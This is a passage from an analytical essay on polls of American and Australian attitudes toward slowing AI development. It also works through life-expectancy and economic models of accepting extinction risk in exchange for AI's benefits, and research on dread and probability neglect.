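In two other polls, respondents chose between caution and innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, in which 80% said regulation should prioritise protecting the public interest and 19% said it should prioritise promoting innovation. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (Rutgers, 2026) reports an August poll in which 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25%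 favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Wording probably explains much of the 21-point gap between the two cautious majorities. Few people would say they are against the public interest, and someone who thinks innovation serves that interest may see no conflict between the two. "Strict" regulation is a more definite demand, and 16% of the Rutgers sample chose neither side.

None of these polls mentions a specific cure or a sum of money that people would lose. Whether people say they would accept later breakthroughs is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept ten more years without a treatment for Alzheimer's disease.

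### Losing a race with China

The AI Policy Institute asked about China in a June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. In the survey, the institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a respondent who cared only about national security could easily choose it.

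In the same survey, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing to stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Here too, people could choose caution without accepting a Chinese lead, since the cautious policy would also restrain China.

A poll by the technology policy think tank ITIF (2024) attached a downside to safety rather than speed. It asked whether the United States should stay at the technological frontier or develop AI responsibly, even if that allowed countries like China to take the lead. Of those polled, 43% chose staying at the frontier, 35% chose responsible development, and 22% chose neither.

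This question is unfair in the opposite direction, because it gives a downside for responsible development and none for staying at the frontier. Still, this is the only one of these polls where respondents were told plainly that the country could lose its lead by being cautious, and where fewer of them chose caution than the alternative.

A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 also mentioned China but had a very different result. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll gave a benefit for each option but no drawback, so a voter could choose the careful approach and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

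Many people seem to make that assumption. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% preferred safety rules to speed, at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and the lead. These views are consistent, because careful development might well keep a country ahead, especially if its rivals' systems fail. But the answers don't show which of the two people would give up if they had to choose.

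The difference between the ITIF result and the others is weak evidence of incoherence, because the polls differed in the downside of caution as well as in wording. Someone could consistently favour caution when it means missing a few breakthroughs but oppose it when it might let China take the lead.

When pollsters ask about each goal separately, respondents usually rate winning the AI race as less important than safety. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults in the September AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. These ratings don't measure trade-offs, since a respondent can call every goal important, but they suggest that some people would not put the race first if they had to choose.

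Some people may also doubt that AI helps in the race. In the spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 5% expected AI to have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China", while 43% expected a negative one. Yet in a Fox News poll, 38% of voters said AI helps US competitiveness with other countries, and 32% said it hurts. Some of Annenberg's respondents may have meant that AI would make the rivalry more dangerous, not that the United States would lose.

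### Who pays for the polls

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for more cautious AI development, so it has an interest in finding that voters are cautious. TIME reports that before the China survey, the institute had found that 82% wanted to slow AI down because of the risk of an accidental catastrophe and 8% wanted to speed it up.

Other sponsors lean the other way. When ITIF published its poll, Daniel Castro, director of its data policy centre, said policymakers needed to keep the United States on course in the AI race and build public support for this. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in technology. Fox News, Axios and Rutgers don't campaign on AI regulation. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly run the Fox News polls.

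The next table compares all these results. The lead for caution is the percentage who chose the cautious option minus the percentage who chose speed or innovation.

| Poll | Stated cost of caution | Lead for caution |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, before June 2024 (TIME) | None | +74 |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Slower development | +71 |
| Fox News, May 2026 (Balara) | Innovation comes second | +61 |
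| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | None, though speed keeps the US ahead | About +60 |
| Axios Harris, 2025 (Axios) | Delayed breakthroughs | +54 |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | None, though light rules promote innovation | +34 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | None, though speed outpaces China | +27 |
| ITIF, 2024 | China may take the lead | −8 |

The majority for caution clearly isn't just a product of campaigners' polling. Gallup found a lead for caution nearly as large as the largest in the AI Policy Institute's polls, even though Gallup's partner had, if anything, reason to hope for the opposite.

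A poll's sponsor can still make a majority look more extreme than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults by another group that campaigns for regulation. In the survey, 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Someone who wants fast development with strong rules fits neither description. Also, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Proof of safety is an attractive condition, but respondents may not have considered that it could take decades or be impossible.

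Industry groups use similar methods. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which surveyed 1,978 registered voters for the technology trade group, reports that 69% were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI, potentially threatening America's long-term security. The pollsters described the threat in the question itself, then asked whether people were worried about it. These voters might well have agreed with the Future of Life Institute's respondents if both groups had answered both sets of questions.

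A good test would randomly assign people in one sample to read either the AI Policy Institute's question or ITIF's. Separate polls also differ in who answered and when, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

### Whether cautious people expect benefits

A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center suggests that people can want more caution about AI without dismissing everything it could do. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports the answers of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, while 42% expected a negative one, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But 57% expected a positive effect on medical research and discoveries.

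The 57% who expect medical progress and the 65% who want more regulation add up to 122% of the sample, so at least 22% must hold both views. The overlap would be about 37% if the two views were unrelated, but these totals don't show the actual figure.

The full results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center allow the same calculation for smaller groups.

| Group | Positive for medical research | Too little regulation | Smallest possible overlap |
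|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57% | 77% | 34% |
| Republicans | 57% | 53% | 10% |
| Aged 18–29 | 43% | 70% | 13% |
| Aged 65 and over | 63% | 73% | 36% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 31% | 67% | 0% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily | 72% | 60% | 32% |

Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to expect AI to help medical research, yet Democrats were 24 points more likely to want more regulation. Low hopes for AI in medicine can't explain much of that gap, although more Republicans than Democrats expected a "very positive" effect (33% against 24%). People over 65 had higher hopes for AI in medicine than people under 30 and were at least as keen on regulation. Only the comparison by AI use looks like the affect heuristic. People who didn't use AI expected far less medical benefit than heavy users and were somewhat more likely to want regulation.

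A cross-tabulation, which shows how people who gave one answer replied to another question, is better evidence than a minimum. Among those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. Pessimists favored regulation more, as we would expect whether they were reasoning well or badly. But even without the 22% who expected a very negative effect, a majority of about 60% said the government had done too little.

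This doesn't prove that caution is free of distortion. Respondents give up nothing by saying that the government has done too little, and more regulation needn't mean slower AI. More importantly, the medical question measures whether people expect a benefit, not how large a benefit they expect. When dread lowered Daniel's rating from 8 to 4, he still expected some benefit, and he might well have told Annenberg that AI's effect on medical research would be "somewhat positive", which would put him among the 57%.

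Questions about larger benefits give mixed results. In a survey published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The others may expect this later, so the figure isn't a clean measure of how much people think AI can do. In YouGov's late May poll, 65% agreed that AI will open up new ways of doing things that we can't even imagine today. The same percentage thought AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 30% held both views.

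Cautious people may also think the benefits are real but will go to somebody else. In the early May poll, only 36% thought AI was likely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. YouGov found that 55% of this group were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, whereas 69% of those who thought such gains unlikely were pessimistic. CBS News (2026) found something similar when it asked about AI companies' aims. It found that 71% said the companies were trying to encourage AI's use for scientific and medical advances and 78% said they were trying to give themselves more power, so at least 49% must have said both.

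This fits an explanation based on trust better than one based on a general dread of AI. The Gallup survey does too. Among those who preferred safety rules, 30% trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, since that 30% trusted AI and still wanted the rules.

### Medical scans and a benefit people must accept

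Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,397 adults. Interviewers asked people to suppose an AI tool had been proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Even then, only 3% would rely solely on the AI, while 14% would rely solely on a human and 81% wanted both.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interprets this as a lack of trust in AI. That may be part of it, but wanting both can make sense even for someone who accepts the question's premise that the AI is better than a human, because the two together could do better than the AI alone. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours in every 100 and the human misses 10. If their mistakes are unrelated and a doctor follows up anything that either of them spots, together they miss one tumour in 200. They would also raise more false alarms, but many patients would accept that.

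Only the 14% who want a human alone to read their scans reject the benefit outright, while 84% would use the AI in some way. In the same poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, so at least 58% both wanted more regulation and would let AI help read their scans. This is some of the best polling evidence that people can accept a benefit and still want caution, though using a proven tool in a hospital is very different from developing more powerful AI quickly.

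People were less positive when Quinnipiac didn't ask them to assume a benefit. Only 43% thought AI would do more good than harm in health care, and 45% thought the reverse. Annenberg got a much more positive result in almost the same weeks, but it asked about medical research. People seem to distinguish between discovering a drug and looking after a patient, much as the Germans in Brauner's survey distinguished between AI diagnosing an illness and AI deciding on the treatment.

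Quinnipiac also asked people how much they knew about AI, how excited they were and how concerned.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very or somewhat excited | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 44% | 50% |
| A good amount | 44% | 39% |
| Just some | 37% | 35% |
| Hardly anything | 12% | 31% |

Excitement and strong concern both rise with knowledge, which resembles Cleo's view in version A that AI will be powerful for good and ill. But among people who said they knew a great deal, 44% were excited and 50% were very concerned, and these could be entirely different people, as in version B. If we include those who were somewhat concerned, 79% of this group were concerned, so at least 23% were both excited and concerned. The Future of Life Institute likewise found that people who knew more about AI tended to appreciate both its upsides and its downsides, and wanted tighter safeguards.

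The most recent poll to cover both hopes and fears, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026), fits this pattern. It found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about scientific advances and wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

### Older and younger people

In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to develop AI slowly, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z, the youngest group. Older people were also more cautious in other polls. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 88% of voters over 65 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. In a YouGov poll, 79% of people over 65 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30.

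Older people's caution about AI doesn't seem to come mainly from seeing little benefit in it. In Annenberg's figures, people over 65 expected more benefit from AI in medicine than people under 30 did. They were also less likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country (32%, against 53% of the youngest group). If low estimates of benefit caused most of the caution, younger people should be the ones who most want to slow AI down.

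Older people also have more to lose from a delay in medical research, since they have less time to wait for a cure. Perhaps they care a lot about their grandchildren's safety, didn't think of cures when they read the word "breakthroughs", or doubt that a faster pace would bring a cure in time for them.

The age pattern reverses when speed means staying ahead of China. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, Balara found that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to support a slower pace over forging ahead, although majorities of both wanted caution. A likely reason is that older people care more about the United States leading in AI. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), people over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to call this extremely or very important.

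A general dread of AI would not produce this reversal, because people who feel it should favour caution whatever the alternative is. Older Americans seem to have weighed what they would lose and minded a Chinese lead more than delayed breakthroughs. This is modest evidence for coherent values. But the polls took place months apart, and Gallup (2026) reports that young adults in particular have become more sceptical of AI, so a change in their views may explain part of the reversal.

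Even people who weigh the alternatives carefully have to guess how likely a catastrophe is and how long the delay would be. One person who chooses caution may be imagining a 1% chance of catastrophe and a twenty-year delay, while another imagines a 50% chance and a one-year delay. Their values could be very different, but to find out, a pollster would have to state the odds, as researchers in Australia have done.

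## Survey choices with stated odds of catastrophe, and what they imply

In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), 933 Australians considered trade-offs with stated odds of catastrophe. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

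Affective distortion explains the last result less easily than it explains the American polls. Daniel's dread led him to underestimate AI's benefits, but the Australians who refused the 1% risk didn't have to estimate anything. If they accepted the figures in the question, they refused because of their values or because they didn't weigh the figures at all.

Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, uses the survey to argue for AI-specific regulation. His article doesn't give the exact wording of the questions or define a catastrophe, and the definition matters a lot. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, an outcome can count as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so a 1% risk of a catastrophe of that size would give each person roughly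 a 1 in 800,000 chance of dying. It would be very odd to give up 20 years of life to avoid that.

The arithmetic below assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth. That assumption makes refusal easiest to defend, but respondents may have imagined something milder.

### The comparison with aviation

In the same survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. According to Noetel, AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation by expert forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates.

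He doesn't show the calculation, but we can roughly reconstruct it from his other figures. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times the risk would be 600,000 deaths a year. That fits his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, with about 330 people on each. He also says that forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, a 2% risk would mean 160 million expected deaths, or 2.1 million a year over 75 years. That is 14,000 times aviation's toll, well above the published figure of 4,000.

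Both published figures are roughly right if the average catastrophe kills about 30% of humanity. A 2% risk is then about 4,300 times aviation's toll, and a 12% risk is about 26,000 times. The comparison therefore seems to be based on a milder definition of catastrophe than extinction.

It also compares total deaths, although many people never fly. If 600,000 of 8 billion people die each year, each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 13,000. Noetel puts the risk of death on a single flight at 1 in 30 million, so this equals the risk of taking about six flights every day for a year. On either measure, the forecasters think AI is far more dangerous than flying.

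It is much less clear what the 94% wanted. To match aviation's 150 deaths a year, the risk of such a catastrophe by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 200,000. The ten-year delay that 80% supported would leave a risk of 0.5%, a thousand times higher. These answers don't conflict, because people can support an improvement without being satisfied by the result. But I doubt many respondents had a figure like 1 in 200,000 in mind. "As safe as aviation" may just have made them think of inspections, licences and planes that almost never crash.

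Passengers didn't choose aviation's one-in-a-billion standard either. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, traces it to a consensus among experts. The paper calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for AI, because society has never agreed on them for many of AI's new uses. A single survey question is a poor substitute for that deliberation, especially one that doesn't mention what people would have to give up for aviation-level safety. The refusal of a 1% risk is more informative, because respondents had to give something up.

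### Counting only one's own years

Suppose a person cares only about how many years they can expect to live. They have L years left, and AI would add g years if it didn't kill everyone immediately. If p is the risk of catastrophe, they should accept when

**(1 − p) × (L + g) > L**

which is the same as **p < g ÷ (L + g)**.

Someone with 40 years left who would gain 20 has a break-even risk of 20 ÷ 60, or one third. At a 1% risk, they can expect 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 years instead of 40. By refusing, they would give up more than 19 years of expected life, not counting the value of solving climate change.

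The formula can also be used to infer a person's values from their choice. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk is worth taking for any gain of more than about five months. A person who refuses that risk for 20 extra years must therefore value those years at less than about five months of ordinary life, or care about something other than their own expected years.

Impatience could account for some of the gap, because the extra years come at the end of life. If the person discounts the future by 3% a year, the break-even risk falls from 33% to about 16%. Lowering it to 1% would take a discount rate of about 11% a year, at which a year of life four decades away counts for about an eightieth as much as the coming year. Some people may be that impatient, but it would be surprising if half of Australians were.

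People also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, although accepting and declining are equally good under the formula. He models this by making each additional year worth a little less than the one before, with a rate of decline taken from health economics. Applied to the Australian offer, that rate lowers the break-even risk from 33% to 26%. For it to fall to 1% this way, a person would have to value 40 more years only about 10% more than one more year, which hardly anyone does.

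### Waiting ten years at 40 and at 80

The delay question gives a very different result. Suppose AI again adds 20 years to the life of everyone alive when it arrives, and that people otherwise die exactly when expected. A 40-year-old has 40 years left. Without the delay, she can expect 0.95 × 60 = 57 years. With it, she lives ten years for certain and then has a 99.5% chance of another 50, which makes 10 + 49.75 = 59.75 years, a gain of 2.75 years.

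Without the delay, an 80-year-old with nine years left can expect 0.95 × 29 = 27.6 years. With it, he dies a year before AI arrives and loses nearly 19 of those years. Some 80-year-olds will live another decade, and if 40% do, the average loss is closer to 11 years, which is still large.

| Age | Years left | Break-even risk for 20 more years | Years gained from a 10-year delay | Years gained from a 50-year delay |
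|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 25% | +3.7 | +3.9 |
| 40 | 40 | 33% | +2.8 | −17.0 |
| 60 | 25 | 44% | +2.1 | −17.8 |
| 80 | 9 | 69% | −18.6 | −18.6 |

The last column assumes that a 50-year delay also cuts the risk to 0.5%.

Most adults under about 70 would therefore support the ten-year delay out of self-interest alone. The majority support for a 50-year delay needs another explanation, since only people with more than 50 years left would live to see the benefit.

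The case for the shorter delay also doesn't depend on thinking that AI has little to offer. A 40-year-old who is almost certain to be alive in ten years gains from waiting whether AI would add no years to her life, 20 years or a thousand. She gains more from waiting if AI would add more years, because the delay gives her a better chance of living to enjoy them. If dread made her underestimate how many years AI would add, that error would not explain why she favoured delay.

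This changes if AI makes each year better as well as adding years, because she then spends ten years without the improvement. In this example, she should oppose the delay if AI would make life more than about 38% better. If she would have expected a 60% improvement but dread lowers her estimate to 20%, she switches from opposing the delay to supporting it, as Daniel did.

By this arithmetic, older people should want AI soonest, yet in American polls they were generally the keenest to slow it down. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that older Australians are also more sceptical of AI. Bostrom gives several reasons why people's stated preferences may not match their narrow interests, including love for a grandchild. Suppose the 80-year-old has two children of about 50 and four grandchildren of about 20. Together, the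 six gain about 19 years from the ten-year delay, slightly more than he loses. If he cares about each of them as much as himself, he should narrowly favour the delay.

### Economic growth against extinction

Besides extending life, AI could make people much richer, and economists have asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for that wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off.

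Economists call this the curvature of utility, where utility is a number for how well off someone is. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can rise without limit, but with a curvature above 1 it has a ceiling. Jones sets the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. With a curvature of 2, this puts today's utility at 6 and the ceiling at 7. Even infinite wealth would then raise utility by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero.

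In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. Society should keep it running until people are so rich that another year of growth isn't worth the risk to their lives. That point comes when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, since 10% growth is ten times the 1% risk. With a curvature of 1, people reach it after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a curvature of 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%.

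In Jones's model, if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature of the utility function. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about whether to build AI at all because one thinks it is twice as dangerous as the other does. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

His second model has a single risk at the start, which is closer to the Australian question. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

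| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Someone with a curvature of 3 would come close to refusing a 1% risk if AI offered only wealth. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, raises the acceptable risk to more than 25%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are measured in the same units. Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, but an extra year of life keeps its value. In an article by SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, he calls the size of the change a surprise.

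The break-even formula gives a similar answer. Someone with 100 years left who would gain another 100 should accept a risk of up to 50%. Discounting the future by 1% a year, as the model does, lowers this to 25%, and the extra consumption accounts for the small remaining difference. The Australian offer included 20 more years of life, so even a strong indifference to wealth can't explain why people refused it.

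In Jones's model, the acceptable risk also depends on income, because a year of life is worth more relative to consumption for rich people than for poor people. The poor have more to gain from growth and should accept larger risks. A survey in a poor country might find far more people willing to take the 1% risk than one in a rich country, even if respondents in both countries were equally rational.

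Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions from a similar model. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for everyone whether to build AI that can do all economically valuable work. If the AI shares human goals, the economy grows by as much as 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If it doesn't, everyone dies immediately. With the future discounted by 3% a year, the planner would accept a 45% risk when the curvature is 1, but only 0.28% when it is 1.5 and about 0.001% when it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, apparently because a probability of 0.0028 acquired a percent sign.)

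Much of this caution seems to come from an assumption about how poor people would have to be for life to be no better than death. The planner's utility is zero at that level of consumption, and the published figures fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times as much. That would put the minimum at about a dollar a year, which nobody can live on. With a curvature of 1.5, this ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using his six and leaving everything else unchanged raises the risk the planner accepts from 0.28% to about 16%.

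I would therefore not use the 0.28% figure to defend people who refuse a 1% risk. The model's other result depends less on this assumption. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a large amount to reduce the risk, even when utility has no ceiling and the planner is willing to gamble. A person can think a gamble worth taking and still give up a lot to improve the odds. Many Australians may see it this way, since at least 30% supported the ten-year delay without refusing the 1% risk.

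### Bostrom's case for going ahead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

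Bostrom calculates that people could expect to live about 1,400 years if AI kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. By the break-even formula, someone with 40 years left should then accept any risk of extinction below 1 − (40 ÷ 1,400), or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would again be one third.

Besides comparing building superintelligence today with never building it, Bostrom works out how long to wait while researchers make it safer. If success would give people more than a thousand years of life, the rule is roughly to keep waiting while each year's safety work lowers the risk of extinction by more than a person's risk of dying that year. The wait is short if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. It is also short if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, unless the risk is so high that never launching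 is better. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so under many of his assumptions the best plan is to develop it quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

On these assumptions, the delay that 80% of Australians supported would reduce expected life from 1,330 years to about 1,090. It would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points over ten years, or about 0.45 points a year. But the average person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so more than a fifth of people would die during the delay.

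But 2.5% is too high, because the 170,000 daily deaths he cites amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. His model correctly puts the average number of remaining years at 40, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people die when they are old. If about 8% of people die over the decade, expected life with the delay is about 1,290 years, which is still less than without it, but by 40 years instead of 240. Waiting is better for anyone with less than about a 5% chance of dying in the next ten years, which in a rich country includes most people under 50. A 40-year-old Australian could therefore accept nearly all of his reasoning and still vote for the delay.

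Bostrom's stronger objection to the survey question is that real pauses may not make AI safer. Work might move to military projects or less careful countries. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances dangerously fast once the pause ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent. The question avoided these problems by stating that the delay would cut the risk to 0.5%. If a pause instead raised the risk from 5% to more than 6%, even the 40-year-old in the earlier example would be worse off waiting. Her support for the delay in the survey therefore doesn't necessarily mean she would support any pause that a government could arrange.

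Others reject his estimate of the odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he discusses, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If they put the risk above 97% and expected it to stay there, they could share his values, apply his formula, and conclude that superintelligence shouldn't be built.

People who accept Bostrom's odds can still object to his surgery comparison. A patient decides about their own body, and their children survive if the operation fails. With superintelligence, a few people would decide for everyone, and nobody would survive a failure. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays could be best for those generations if the delays made extinction less likely.

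### When refusing a 1% risk makes sense

A coherent person could refuse the Australian offer for several reasons, though some of them require rather extreme beliefs.

Concern for future generations can justify refusal fairly easily. A person with 40 years left to live and 20 more to gain should refuse a 1% risk of extinction if they think extinction is at least 50 times as bad as the loss of the years that people now alive have left. For someone who counts future people equally and assumes the population stays at 8 billion, extinction is that bad if humanity would otherwise last more than about 2,000 years. Humans have already existed for hundreds of thousands of years, so this is a modest assumption.

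The models above mostly leave out this concern. Growiec and Prettner's planner, who discounts the future by 3% a year, would accept AI that was certain to wipe out humanity, as long as this happened at least 196 years after the AI took over. I think most people would find that appalling. In Jones's model, valuing the future more highly lowers the acceptable risk when AI brings only wealth. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%.

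However, the effect reverses if AI also halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. The acceptable risk then rises from 30% to 91%. So a person who refuses for the sake of future generations must also believe something else, for example that people could develop the same medicine later and more safely. The 80% who supported a ten-year delay may well believe this. Anyone who refuses for this reason must also think that extinction would be much worse for future generations than climate change, since the offer included a solution to climate change.

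Strong risk aversion can explain these choices only if it is aversion to extinction itself, because aversion to losing one's own years would have to be absurdly strong, as the earlier calculation showed. Jones concedes that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, and that many people think these are different. Growiec and Prettner offer a possible evolutionary reason. When some people die, the survivors can have children and continue the species, but nothing can make up for the death of everyone.

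Respondents may also not believe the offer. Doubt about the benefit alone would explain a refusal only if a person with 40 years left put the chance of getting the extra 20 at under 2%. Doubt about both the benefit and the stated risk is a much more plausible explanation. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of getting the 20 years can expect to gain only five, so their break-even risk is 5 ÷ 45, or 11%. They should refuse if they think the true risk is 12%, the top of the forecasters' range. Noetel reports that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so many respondents may have assumed that 1% was too low.

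Here too, affective distortion could still have influenced the result. If dread makes a person replace "20 more years" with "probably nothing" and "1%" with "much more than that", their refusal depends on distorted estimates even though the question stated both figures. Asking respondents whether they believed those figures would help to identify such people, but it couldn't show whether their doubts came from dread or from a reasonable distrust of companies.

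The last reason is an objection to imposing the risk on others. Someone might accept a 1% risk of death for 20 more years of life, as many patients do when they agree to an operation, but refuse to impose it on 8 billion people who haven't agreed. Half of Australians are against the gamble, so going ahead would expose many people to a danger they had rejected. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk.

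But refusing also imposes a choice on others, because old and sick people who would have taken the gamble will die without the treatment. Anyone who refuses on these grounds must think exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to save them from an existing one. Many people do think so. Doctors, for example, may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. Researchers could find out how common this reason is by asking half of a sample whether they would take the 1% risk for themselves alone, and the other half whether they would take it for everyone.

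## Whether answers respond to numbers, information and reflection

Some of the Australians who refused a 1% risk of catastrophe may have weighed it against the benefits. Others may have pictured the catastrophe without considering its probability, in which case they would also have refused a one-in-a-million risk. Researchers can learn more about such answers by changing the odds, giving people new information, or asking them to explain their answers and think for longer.

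### Fear of a possibility

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people judge how bad and how likely a danger is and, at the same time, have an immediate feeling about it, such as worry or dread. The judgment and the feeling usually agree. When they don't, as with a nervous passenger who knows that a crash is very unlikely, the feeling often determines what the person does.

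In the affect heuristic, by contrast, feeling changes the judgment itself. Suppose instead that Daniel's dread had not changed his ratings, and he put AI's benefit at 8 and its risk at 2. The simple rule would then give +2. He might still favour delay because the thought of catastrophe frightens him, even though a pollster who checked his ratings would find nothing wrong with them.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that feelings respond largely to mental images, which hardly change with the odds. People picture winning the lottery in much the same way whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. They cite experiments in which participants waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock. Participants' bodies reacted more when the possible shock was stronger, but the chance of a shock made no difference unless it was zero.

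Sunstein calls this insensitivity to the odds "probability neglect". *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) provides well-known evidence for it. In one of its studies, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe from an earlier version of the paper, participants stated the most they would pay to avoid an unpleasant outcome.

| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
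|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A brief but painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. Participants offered 70 times that. They also overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, but only by a factor of five.

A reaction like this could explain the Australian refusals even if respondents had high hopes for AI. Suppose a 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years reacts to a 1% risk of catastrophe as if it were 70%. If the risk were 70%, accepting the offer of 20 extra years would reduce her expected remaining years from 40 to 0.3 × 60 = 18, and she would be right to refuse.

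However, another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments did not replicate. They asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when the chance of getting it was only 1%, 70% did. Each group had 20 people, so the difference was seven people. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people. They found that 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. About half of the participants chose the kiss in both studies, so it hadn't lost its appeal.

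Klein and colleagues didn't retest the electric shock, and dread may affect people differently from a pleasant prospect. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz studied unpleasant outcomes in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014). They asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with different side effects, and between pairs of bets in which they could lose the sums they had named.

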